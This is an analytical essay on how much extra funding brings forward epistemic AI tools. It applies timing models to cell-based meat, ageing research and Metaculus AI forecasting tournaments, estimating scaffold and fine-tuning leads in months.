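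When a funder is alone in a field, no one else will finish the work. The funder can spend a dollar this year, with some chance of getting the solution a year earlier, or invest it and spend it next year. Cotton-Barratt finds that total spending to date should be about twice the yearly benefit, assuming a real interest rate of 3% and at least an even chance of success before total spending reaches a thousand times its current level. A charity that thought an ethical adviser would be worth $30 million a year, and that no company would ever build one, should be willing to spend around $60 million in total before it considered waiting.

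The logarithmic argument fails when people know something about the structure of the problem. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines an unpredictable part with a predictable one that takes 1,000 units, so spending 500 units can't succeed even with good luck. In another case, people know a slow, repetitive method that takes 100,000 units and are looking for a shortcut, so the chance of success jumps at 100,000. Some epistemic tools may resemble this second case. A team could probably build a good fact checker by paying experts to check a very large number of claims and training a model on the results, and the main uncertainty is whether a much cheaper method would work.

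### Two published estimates

Two campaigns in other fields have published rough estimates of how much time extra funding gains. Both estimates depend heavily on how much funding would have come anyway.

In *The extreme cost-effectiveness of cell-based meat R&D* (2020), the animal advocate Stijn Bruers estimated how much sooner a donation would make meat grown from cells as cheap as meat from animals. He estimated that the world spent €100 million a year on the research, from about 100 companies and university units with ten employees each, at €100,000 per employee. He assumed that spending would stay at that level until the product could compete on price. Removing a year's money would then delay arrival by a year, so one extra euro would bring it forward by about a third of a second, and an extra €10 million by five weeks.

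Humans kill about 100 billion land animals a year for food, and Bruers gave cell-based meat a 10% chance of replacing animal farming. Multiplying these figures by the time gained per euro gives 100 land animals spared per euro, or 1,000 vertebrates including fish. He worked only in powers of ten, so the estimates are not meant to be more precise than a factor of two or three.

The estimate depends most on the assumption of a constant budget. If spending had grown by 25% a year for ten years, it would have been about nine times higher at arrival, and each euro would have gained a ninth as much time. In fact, the field seems to have run into financial trouble. FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) reported that many investors were withdrawing and that several of the larger companies had closed for lack of money, although it also described a new view that prices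 might soon match those of ordinary meat. With a smaller budget, the formula gives each euro a larger effect, but the arrival date is also further away. If all other funders left, there would be no default arrival date to bring forward, and a donor would be deciding whether the product arrived at all.

Bruers also gave a higher estimate of 100,000 land animals per euro, 1,000 times the other figure. He assumed that the research would take 100 years, that only a tenth of the money was a real cost because consumers would eventually repay the rest, and that without cell-based meat people would farm animals for another 10,000 years. He then divided the whole benefit by the whole cost, which gives each euro an average share of an invention that the other euros would probably have produced anyway. The result doesn't measure time gained, so the lower estimate is a better guide to what an extra euro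 does.

The other example comes from research on ageing. Emanuele Ascani, in *Why SENS makes sense*, quotes an estimate by Aubrey de Grey, chief science officer of the SENS Research Foundation, which looks for ways to repair the damage ageing does to the body. De Grey wants medicine to reach the point where it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He said that with a billion dollars his field could do three years' work in the first year, two years' work in the second and a year and a half's in the third, "and so on". In total, he thought, this would bring the defeat of ageing forward by about ten years and save perhaps 400 million lives. Ascani divides the billion dollars by the 400 million lives and gets $2.50 per life.

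De Grey expects the speed-up to fade because each bit of progress will attract other money, as in the effort model with a growing field. The figures he lists don't obviously add up to ten years, however. The extra progress is two years, then one, then half a year, which would total four years if it kept halving. The total could reach ten only if the advantage faded more slowly than it does in the three years he describes.

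The foundation had been spending between $3 million and $5 million a year. Dividing $1 billion by $4 million would give a gain of 250 years, which is impossible because a tool can't be brought forward to a date before the money arrives. The simple formula works only for sums that are small compared with the work remaining. De Grey avoids this result by assuming strongly diminishing returns. He said that ten times more money would make the research go "a couple of times faster", and elsewhere put the limit at about three times. If ten times the money makes research two to three times faster, speed grows as spending raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.48. The worked example uses 0.5, so his guess about duplication is similar or more pessimistic.

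Ascani noticed that no reasons were given for this speed-up and planned to ask about them. The post also argues that other funders were unlikely to step in, since the foundation's spending had stayed in the same range for years. This fits poorly with de Grey's answer. If other funding does not respond to progress, the speed-up fades more slowly and the gain is larger, but there is also less reason to expect extra money to attract more.

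An earlier post, *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* (Ascani, 2019), lists factors that affect the number of years gained. They include how long another group would take to do the same project, whether a general technology such as advanced AI would make the project unnecessary, and the chance that the goal is never reached. The dollar figure in the later post doesn't explicitly include any of these.

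Ascani (2019) also argues mathematically that how fast a treatment spreads doesn't affect the value of getting it sooner. This is right if earlier arrival moves the whole adoption curve by the same amount, so that when a tool arrives six months earlier, people who start using it in its fifth year also start six months earlier. It is wrong when something else fixes the date of adoption, such as a ministry's practice of buying software only in September.

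### The rising-curve model

When many AI tools arrive depends on general progress in AI rather than on total spending by people who care about the tool. For example, a general-purpose model may become good enough at checking facts because its developer has spent billions making it better at everything. A small team can't change the pace of that progress much and can only add to what the general model can do.

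Suppose that general progress raises performance on some test by r points a month, and that targeted work adds a fixed gain of g points. To reach any given score, the general model needs to climb g points further than the specialised system, so it gets there later by:

lead = g ÷ r

If general models gain two points a month and a scaffold adds eight, the scaffold gives a four-month lead. The lead doesn't depend on the target score, just as the time gained in the effort model doesn't depend on the total cost. The estimated gap of about nine months in AI forecasting is a lead of this kind.

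The cost of each month gained depends on the cost of adding points and the speed of general progress. If the eight-point scaffold costs $500,000 and general models improve by two points a month, it gives a four-month lead at $125,000 a month. If general progress then speeds up to four points a month, the lead shrinks to two months and each month costs $250,000. Returns also diminish, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If another $500,000 adds only four more points, it buys two more months when general models improve by two points a month, and each costs $250,000.

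The gain may also shrink as general models improve. A scaffold that prompts a model to search the web adds little once developers have trained models to search well unprompted. The relevant g is its value when the specialised system reaches the required score, which measurements on last year's model will often overstate.

Calculating time gained from the lead requires subtracting what others would have added. If a rival would have released a scaffold worth six points at about the same time, the team has added only two points, and the time gained is one month instead of four.

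In both models, the time gained is the amount added divided by the rest of the world's speed at the end. The models differ in where that speed comes from, and so in when they apply. The effort model suits work that general AI progress doesn't do as a by-product, such as recording how experts reason, checking an archive by hand or persuading newspapers to trust a tool. The rising-curve model suits accuracy on tasks at which every new AI model improves.

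Many tools need both kinds of progress. Suppose an aid for policy advisers needs a general model of a certain quality, which will exist in March 2029, and a well-checked archive of past policy decisions, which a field spending a steady $20 million a year will finish in December 2029. A scaffold that brings the model date forward by four months gains nothing, because the archive isn't ready. An extra $10 million for the archive gains six months. A further $10 million would finish the archive in December 2028 but gain only three months, because the model wouldn't be ready until March 2029. The scaffold would then gain another three months by bringing the model date forward to November 2028, so that the aid would be ready when the archive is finished in December.

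Automation may change which model fits a given kind of work. If AI systems will be able to do a year of archive work in a month, a team that does that work by hand today makes the archive available only about a month sooner. In the effort model, this is equivalent to a very large rise in spending when those systems arrive.

### The missing inputs for epistemic tools

Bruers and de Grey each give a rough estimate of the cost of gaining a year. Forethought discusses qualitatively how markets, automation and changes in AI methods could shrink the gain from speeding up AI applications, but doesn't estimate how many dollars or person-years it would take to gain a month.

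To estimate the time gained per dollar, we first need the field's budget. Grants for forecasting research and investment in start-ups are reasonably easy to count. But a company that improves its chatbot's accuracy doesn't report how much of the cost counts as work on fact-checking, and it may not know. The budget estimate could easily change by a factor of ten depending on how much of that cost is included, and the estimated time gained would change by as much. The budget when the tools arrive is even harder to estimate, since it depends on how much AI labour people will have by then.

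Researchers can estimate g and r for forecasting because it has public, scored tests. Fact-checking tools could have such tests too, although people would have to agree on which claims are true. Ethical reasoning has no answer key, so nobody can measure g or r there. The effort model doesn't help much there either, because it requires a point at which the tool counts as finished.

How other funders would respond is also mostly a guess. The estimate that markets might take a year or two to adjust is about the right sort of number to put into the model, but no data support it. The most useful evidence would come from tracking how many engineers competitors moved after a charity entered a field, and how soon.

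## Forecasting bots: a measured lead of about nine months

The rising-curve model needs two numbers: the points that targeted work adds and the points that general models gain each month. For forecasting, both come from tournaments Metaculus has run since July 2024, in which AI systems, usually called bots, predict future events. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so a bot can't have learned them in training, as it might with a published test.

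### How the tournaments work

The series began with four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2024). Metaculus now holds three main tournaments a year, each with $50,000 in prizes, and a $1,000 contest called MiniBench every two weeks. Builders may not step in to help their bots forecast, and they must let Metaculus inspect the code.

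Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers a season that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Some questions asked for a probability, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Others asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or a choice among several options. In the end, 297 questions counted. Of the 173 bots that took part, outsiders built 111 and Metaculus ran the rest.

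Metaculus's own bots are the baseline. They share the simple scaffold described earlier (a search, a plain prompt and five forecasts combined into one). Nearly all of them differ only in the model they run on, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the models. Metaculus left these bots unchanged all season, while the outside builders could move to newer models and rewrite their prompts.

Metaculus compared the bots with a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom it chooses for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of the three days, so they may have had later news than a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't revise the forecast.

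### Where the nine months come from

In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat Metaculus's plain bot running the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. In its synthesis of eleven analyses, Metaculus estimated that the best plain bots gain about 0.9 points a month as new models come out. At that rate, the bots with scaffolds were 5.6 to 12.2 months ahead. The midpoint of the point range, 8 points, gives a lead of 8.9 months.

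Eight points is a modest difference on any one question. Peer scores are logarithmic, so an eight-point lead means the scaffolded bot gave the eventual outcome about 8% more probability on average, for example 65% where the plain bot gave 60%.

The rate of 0.9 points a month comes from fitting a straight line, and another reading of the same trend gives a faster rate. In May 2026, the best plain bot was about 16 points behind the Pros, and Metaculus projected that the line would reach them around June 2027. Closing 16 points in 13 months takes about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the autumn scaffolds were worth four to nine months, with a middle value just under seven. The two rates may differ partly because the line doesn't pass exactly through the best model's score.

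The spring 2026 results, however, suggest that models improved more slowly than the assumed 0.9 points a month. OpenAI's o3, the best of the plain bots in the second quarter of 2025, came fourth among them in spring 2026, with 8.5 points against 11.3 for the leader, GPT-5.1. OpenAI released the two models about seven months apart, so at the assumed rate the gap would have been about 6 points instead of 3. The error ranges overlap, so this may be noise. But if models improved at half the assumed rate during those months, a scaffold's lead was twice as long.

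Scores also may not keep improving in a straight line. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. If they are right, scores will level off near those of the best humans. Scaffolded bots would reach that level first and then have little room to stay ahead.

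A smaller problem is that the units may not match. Part of the evidence for the 0.9 comes from a running leaderboard that uses a "skill score", with GPT-4o set at zero. Metaculus calls this score only "roughly comparable" to the peer scores in tournaments. If one tournament point equalled 1.2 leaderboard points, the nine months would become nearly eleven.

### Picking the winners afterwards

The top five bots ranked highest partly through luck. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence intervals around the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. If ten equally skilled bots each had that much uncertainty and their errors were independent, the top five would score about 1.6 points above their true level on average. Subtracting that from the middle gap of 8 points would cut the lead from nine months to seven.

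Luck can't explain the whole gap, because some of the same bots keep doing well. On the prize list for the last quarter of 2024 in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, pgodzinai was first, GreeneiBot2 third and manticAI fourth. In spring 2026, GreeneiBot2 came first, manticAI fourth and pgodzinai seventh.

The lead also depends on the baseline. Comparing a scaffolded GPT-5 with a plain GPT-5 correctly measures what the scaffold adds. But the lead should be measured against the best general-purpose model available, since people without a scaffold can use any of them. If another plain bot had scored two points higher than plain GPT-5 that autumn, the lead would have been about two months shorter.

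Repeating the calculation with the spring results would be invalid, because the scores for the winner and the best plain bot come from different rankings. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points in a ranking of all the bots. The best plain bot averaged 11.3 in a separate ranking in which Metaculus scored its own bots only against one another. The difference of 7.6 points would convert to about eight and a half months, but peer scores depend on which other bots are in the ranking. If a bot scores 11 against weak opponents and the addition of strong ones raises the field's average by 4 points, the same forecasts score only about 7.

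The full ranking puts a lower limit on the difference. The best plain bot came 18th, so its total was below the tenth-placed bot's 3,750 points. Over its 295 questions, it therefore averaged less than 12.7 points, more than 6 points behind the winner. But part of this gap comes from newer models. In Metaculus's survey, nine of the ten highest-placed outside builders who replied were using GPT-5.4, while the plain bots still ran on the models they had started the season with.

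Informal estimates also disagree. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in July 2026 that several people in the field thought nine months was too low, and he put ordinary models 9 to 12 months behind the specialised state of the art. He later estimated the gap at about six months. Either the lead shrank over the summer or the two figures compare different systems, and he doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

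### From better models to better scaffolds

For the first year, scaffolds seemed to add very little. A plain bot running on GPT-4o came fourth in the first tournament, in the third quarter of 2024. It dropped to 17th in the next quarter and to 44th, second from last, in the third tournament, while its prompt stayed much the same and other people moved to better models. A plain bot running on a newer OpenAI model, o1, won that third tournament, ahead of every outside builder.

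Wilson and Bash analysed that tournament for Metaculus and concluded that the base model mattered most and that extra prompting and infrastructure gave marginal gains. They added that most builders hadn't used o1 because it was expensive, so nobody knew how much a good scaffold around o1 would have added. The early results are weaker evidence against scaffolds than they look, because the tournament largely compared scaffolds on cheaper models with a plain prompt on an expensive one.

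By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 builders who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reported that differences between scaffolds then began to show. Prize-winners called a model about 28 times per question, and the others about 7 times. Metaculus's experiments with automatically improved prompts fit this pattern, because they never raised a weaker model to the level of a frontier one.

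The table shows the highest place Metaculus reports for one of its own bots each season, and the gap between a team of the best bots and the team of Pros.

| Season | Best Metaculus bot | Bots' score against Pros (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
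| Autumn 2025 | 10th | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |

In autumn 2025, the bot that came tenth used a more elaborate search than the rest, and the best plain bot came 14th out of 134. Spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metaculus bot reached the top ten, and the best plain bot came 18th out of 173. Metaculus takes the absence from the top ten as a sign that scaffolds are still improving, but the field had also grown. The best plain bot was in about the top 10.4% in both seasons, down from the top 2% in Q2 2025, when it came second out of 96. So the plain bots lost most of their ground between spring and autumn 2025 and, as a share of the field, hardly any after that.

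Many scaffolds add nothing. In *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a bot builder tested several designs on 30 Metaculus questions. Some used GPT-5-mini, a small model, to search, summarise and forecast in separate steps, and one of these ran three searches on three different models. The extra searches made no detectable difference. A single call to GPT-5-mini with web search did better than the most elaborate design, and a single call to GPT-5.1 did better still.

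The builder scored the bots on how closely they matched Metaculus's human crowd rather than on actual outcomes. That measure is questionable, because when Metaculus tuned a prompt to match the crowd, the tuned version averaged 2.76 points per question on live questions, while the untuned one averaged 4.71. Still, the builder's result is a reminder that the 5 to 11 points describe the best five scaffolds of a season. The average scaffold may help much less, and some do harm.

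### The gap to the professionals

The head-to-head score comparing the bots with the Pros is 100 times the logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. A score of zero means the two did equally well. At −20, the bots gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, for example 57% where the Pros gave 70%. At −1.25, they gave it about 99% as much.

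The gap therefore shrank by almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The two seasons were about nine months apart, so at 0.9 points a month better models would explain about 8 points and leave 11 for everything else, which is the top of the range for good scaffolds. But both seasons' scores are uncertain, and the true improvement could be anywhere from 9 to 28 points. If it was 9, better models explain nearly all of it, but if it was 28, they leave 20 points unexplained, which is probably more than scaffolds can add. The questions and some of the bots also changed between the seasons, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score may have been around −15 throughout the first four seasons.

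Averaging helped the bot team too. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, therefore, the bot team was statistically indistinguishable from the Pro team, but few bots could match a single Pro.

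The seasonal Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and is open to humans and bots. Metaculus's plain bots placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Scaffolded bots have done better. One from the start-up Preseen came third in spring 2026, and AIs took first, second and fifth place in that summer's Cup, which ended in September. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten.

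A single Cup is weak evidence that bots are now better than the best humans. Telling the Future compares the placings to exhibition results. Placings can also vary a lot, and one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place partway through the summer. Hindustan Times adds that the humans who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world and that the questions run for only four months. It also reports that Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

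The Cup offers only a rough check on the nine months, because estimates of when bots will match the Pros differ. The projection has plain bots matching the Pros around June 2027, so bots nine months ahead of them should do so around September 2026, which is when a bot first won. But at a rate of 0.9 points a month, plain bots would not close their 16-point gap until about November 2027, and scaffolded bots would catch the Pros in early 2027. Alexander's calculation in July similarly put parity about six months away. The spring comparison, which averaged ten bots together, came close to parity in the first months of 2026.

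### What the lead cost

For the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus found almost no correlation between the hours a builder reported and the bot's score (r = 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The builders of the top ten bots spent from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, at least a seventeenfold difference. Some effort seemed necessary, since most builders who won nothing reported very few hours, and everyone who reported 80 hours or more won a prize.

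Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) reports that hours and score had a correlation of 0.32 among 41 builders in the spring 2026 survey, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of features tested. A result that strong would turn up by chance about 4% of the time in a single test. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, which should produce one or two such results even if none of the features matter. The number of people on a team had no relationship with the score (r = 0.02).

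Both surveys covered few builders, so their estimates are imprecise and compatible with each other. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.39 in the autumn survey and from about 0.01 to 0.57 in the spring one, so a value of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit both. The respondents were also unrepresentative. Only 48 of the 180 bots' builders appear in the spring analysis, and 62% of them had won a prize, since Metaculus requires winners to reply. If people who put in little time and did badly mostly didn't answer, the correlation among those who did will be too low. It could also be too low because skilled engineers need fewer hours. Extra hours probably help a little, but nobody has shown how much.

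The bots cost little to run. The best 15 prize-winners in the autumn spent about $1.40 per question on calls to models, or $420 for a tournament of 300 questions. The weaker half of the winners spent about $0.50 per question, or $150 for the same tournament. The true cost is somewhat higher than builders report, because Metaculus (2026) offers them free credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and AskNews, a news-search company, also provides its service.

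The cheapest success so far is the bot that won the summer Cup. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, and in September it was also leading Metaculus's $50,000 summer tournament for bots. If we value Liang's time at $100 an hour, the bot cost about $17,000, which is less than $2,000 for each month of lead if it was nine months ahead of plain models.

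### Why one more team would add much less

The price per month of Liang's lead is a poor guide to what a funder would get for another $17,000. We hear about Liang because he won, but the cost of producing a winner includes the bots that didn't win, and most of their builders weren't paid. If the 111 outside bots in the spring tournament took an average of 80 hours each (an invented figure), the field put in about 8,900 hours, or five person-years. At $100 an hour, that is nearly $900,000 of labour for a prize pool of $50,000. Many of the builders are students and hobbyists, and seven of the spring's top ten were hobbyists.

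A funder needs to know how much another team would improve the best available bot. Suppose bot skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a new team is a random draw from that curve. Going from 111 teams to 112 would then raise the expected skill of the best bot by about 0.025 points, or less than a day of progress at 0.9 points a month. Doubling to 222 teams would raise it by about 1.9 points, or two months.

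These figures depend on the invented curve, and a funder wouldn't choose a team at random. A group with an unusual method or exclusive data might do much better than the typical entrant. But when a hundred teams are already competing to build the best bot, and several are close together at the top, one more team is unlikely to improve the best result much, even if it can build an excellent bot for a few thousand dollars.

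A team can do more for the field by publishing what it learns. Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, which anyone may copy, came ninth in autumn 2025 and 11th in the spring. Metaculus offers a template that a beginner can set up in under an hour, and it publishes tests of which search services and prompts help. If a published method added half a point to every bot, it would bring the whole field forward by more than two weeks, compared with less than a day for the extra entrant. Metaculus pays for some of this with grants from the Foresight Institute and Coefficient Giving. Publishing also lets rivals catch up, which would shorten the original builder's lead.

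### Trading profits and other commercial demand

AI forecasting already has investors and customers, so a lot of the work would happen without charity. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another whose company claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them both. Hindustan Times reported the Kalshi figure as $1.94 million and called it the sixth-best return in the site's history.

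These profits are poor evidence of the bots' accuracy. People repeat the story of a 55,000-fold return because it is extreme, and nobody has counted the bots that lost a $35 stake. A bot can also make money without forecasting better than the best humans, by searching hundreds of markets a week for badly priced ones, which would take a person many hours. The portfolio of FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the summer Cup, is a steadier measure. It began with $100,000 on Kalshi in June and had gained 6% by September.

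The profits are better evidence of how quickly others will follow. The founder who made the $2 million told Alexander he could not do it again. His AI had already taken most of the easy money, and people with similar AIs had started to compete for the rest. Alexander also thinks the start-ups have little to protect them from the large AI companies, which could add the same features to ChatGPT and Claude.

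The four start-ups' $15 million is about 85 times the $175,000 that Metaculus pays out in prizes each year. A donor who paid for another accurate, general-purpose forecaster would mostly be duplicating work that traders and investors already have reason to fund. So far the tools haven't been kept private, even though traders have a reason to keep a good forecast secret, since it soon stops being profitable once everyone has seen it. FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that might cost more than $10,000 and take a week from human superforecasters. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might change.

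Metaculus thinks the bottleneck is now the product rather than its accuracy. Companies that tried internal prediction markets often gave them up because writing good questions was difficult and running the markets took time. Bots could do some of this work, and Metaculus suggests putting them into the chat programs and spreadsheets that people already use. It found no study of how well bots answer an organisation's own questions, such as whether a project will finish on time, using the organisation's private documents. Bots may do notably worse on such questions than in the tournaments, because developers train most models on public data.

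## Models trained to forecast, and how long their lead lasts

Most bots in the Metaculus tournaments run on models that large AI companies trained for general use. Some teams train a model specifically to forecast, usually by taking an open-weight model, which others can download and modify, and giving it extra training on that task (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning changes only that model, whereas builders can move a scaffold to a new one. It is worthwhile if it adds accuracy that a scaffold can't and if general models take a long time to catch up.

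### What a trained forecaster learns from

Danny Halawi and colleagues built an influential early system in 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. A model wrote search queries about a question, and the system used them to find news articles from before the question's date. The system ranked the articles, and a model read them and gave a probability. The forecasts were significantly better than those made without search.

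Halawi's group used both actual outcomes and prediction market forecasts to decide which answers to train the model on. A single outcome is weak evidence of how likely an event was. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, training on the outcome alone would treat either 100% or 0% as the right answer, which is 30 or 70 points off. A market forecast of 60% would be only 10 points off. When the market forecast was 60% and the event happened, the group counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct. They left out markets with few participants.

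Lee and colleagues compare training on market prices with training on outcomes. Market prices are the better signal for rare kinds of event, such as US presidential elections. For common kinds, outcomes can be better because luck averages out. If 400 similar events each have a 70% chance, the share that happens will usually be within five points of 70%, whereas a market that is always 10 points too low will stay 10 points off. It is also hard to beat the market with a model trained only on market prices.

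Models also can't be trained to forecast using events already covered by their training data. A model whose data runs to the end of 2025 may recall the answer to a question from 2024 instead of predicting it. Trainers can choose an older model, which leaves more later events to train on, but older models are generally weaker. Lee and colleagues suggest training on events that models recall poorly, such as comparisons between two items, or on invented events.

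### Small models that nearly caught up

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on questions from Polymarket, using the outcomes as the training signal. According to Lee and colleagues, its Brier score improved from 0.214 to 0.197, the level of OpenAI's o1.

Foresight-32B, from the start-up Lightning Rod, was also trained on past events and their outcomes. On past Metaculus questions that Lightning Rod had kept out of the training, it scored 0.179, while Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with about seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211 with prompting alone. Foresight-32B has also ranked first on the sports questions of Prophet Arena, a live test. Sports produce many similar events, so training on outcomes probably works best there, and success in sports may not carry over to geopolitics.

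The scores mean little by themselves. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No. Someone who answered 30% to every question in a set like that would get a Brier score of 0.21 without reading any of them. Comparing two systems' scores on the same questions is more informative.

OpenForecaster, from researchers at Max Planck, also learned from the outcomes of resolved questions. This kind of training brought it and other small open-weight models close to the previous generation of commercial models. It is less clear how well they would do on live questions, since developers have often tested them only on past ones.

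The start-up Mantic worked with Thinking Machines, an AI company, to train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training favours those that score well. Mantic then tested the model on already resolved Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. The model's baseline score, which compares forecasts with a chance guess, rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On a yes-or-no question, answering 50% scores 0 and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100.

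Mantic's best combination in these tests was an average of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and the model it had trained. A model that is no better than the others can still improve an average if it makes different mistakes. Mantic had not used this combination in live forecasting, and its good results in Metaculus tournaments may have come from other models.

Metaculus concludes that training has brought small open-weight models closer to the best general models but not past them. Training may add little that the best models haven't already learned. Or it may add a lot, but nobody outside the large companies can apply it to the best models, which their developers keep closed. If fine-tuning helped a leading model as much as it helped gpt-oss-120b, the result would be well ahead of every general model. Nobody has published such a test, and only a large AI company could run it or allow it. A company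 that thought forecasting was profitable might run it without any charitable effort.

For now, training a small model to forecast saves little time in reaching a given accuracy, because general models have usually reached it already. The small model can still be cheaper to run, and an organisation can keep it on its own computers. That could let a ministry that refuses to send its documents to an outside company start using AI forecasting sooner.

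### Turning a training gain into months

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test, measures how fast general models improve at forecasting. Software writes half of its yes-or-no questions from statistical series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the other half come from prediction platforms. Forecasters who answer at different times get different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) presented a revised version of the test. At that time, the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 points a year.

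Foresight-32B beat the larger model by 0.032, which would be two years of progress at that rate. But ForecastBench's market questions are more like the Metaculus questions in Lightning Rod's test, and on those market questions, models with simple prompts were improving by 0.036 a year. At that rate, 0.032 is about 11 months of progress. Comparing percentages gives about 14 months, since Foresight-32B's score was 15% lower than the larger model's and the best ForecastBench score fell by 13% between October 2024 and October 2025.

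These estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and none of them measures a lead over the best general model, because the larger model wasn't the best one available. If the larger model was a year behind the best, a gain of 14 months would put Foresight-32B two months ahead of the best, and a gain of 11 months would leave it one month behind.

ForecastBench scores can also change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in 2024, but their score was 0.096 in the original paper and 0.081 on the October 2025 leaderboard. This shift of 0.015 is about as large as a year of AI progress, so a difference between scores from two versions of ForecastBench could come entirely from changes in the scoring.

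Mantic's gain is easier to convert, because Metaculus's scores all use logarithms. On yes-or-no questions, 7.2 baseline points equal about 5 peer-score points. General models gain roughly 0.9 peer-score points a month, so the training was worth about five and a half months. That is less than the nine months that Metaculus estimates for good scaffolds, but the tournament also had numerical and multiple-choice questions, for which the conversion gives a larger number. The five and a half months measure how much training improved gpt-oss-120b, which still did not get ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

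### What happens to a bot that stands still

Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot fell in the rankings over the first three tournaments, which gives a rough measure of how quickly a forecaster falls behind if nobody upgrades its model. The table also covers a fourth tournament and a second plain bot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Tournament | GPT-4o bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | 13th of 55 |
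| Q4 2024 | 17th of 44 | 42nd of 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 44th of 45 | 34th of 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 82nd of 96 | 54th of 96 |

The Claude bot came close to last in its second tournament but had climbed back to the middle by its fourth, which makes it seem less likely that bots always decline over time as the GPT-4o bot did.

Ranks are a crude measure. A newcomer starts with zero points, in the middle of the table, so a bot with a negative total can drop several places just because more people enter. The GPT-4o bot also changed slightly, since Metaculus switched its news source after the first tournament and OpenAI made small changes to the model. From early 2025 the tournaments also included numerical and multiple-choice questions, which bots found difficult.

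An old model can stay competitive for a while. In a tournament in the first quarter of 2025, a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot used only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and came eighth, 36 places above the plain GPT-4o bot. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, credit the difference to better prompts and software tools. Mantic came third in the same tournament with o3-mini, a cheap general model, and planned to replace it with models of its own.

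A fine-tuned model is harder to keep up to date than a scaffold. When a better general model comes out, the owner of a scaffold can plug it in, while the owner of a fine-tuned model has to train again. The old training questions may not be reusable, because the newer model may have learned the answers from news in its training data. The case for Forethought's preference for datasets over scaffolds is therefore weaker for forecasting than for most tasks. Finnveden's proposal to have AI systems keep writing new questions avoids this problem by renewing the supply every day.

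Old knowledge also makes a model worse in absolute terms. On the Daily Oracle benchmark, models' performance on true-or-false questions about the news fell 21.5% over four years as their training data aged, or less than half a percent a month. Search made up for only part of the loss. Over the life of most forecasting bots, rivals with newer models are probably a bigger threat than aging knowledge.

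### Whether AI has caught up with the superforecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended its trend line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the calculation in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and got the same month. The gap was then 0.017 points, or about a year of progress. They also expected AI to match superforecasters on statistical questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. The overall date was later than both, perhaps because different systems were leading on each kind of question.

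Human forecasters were less optimistic about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

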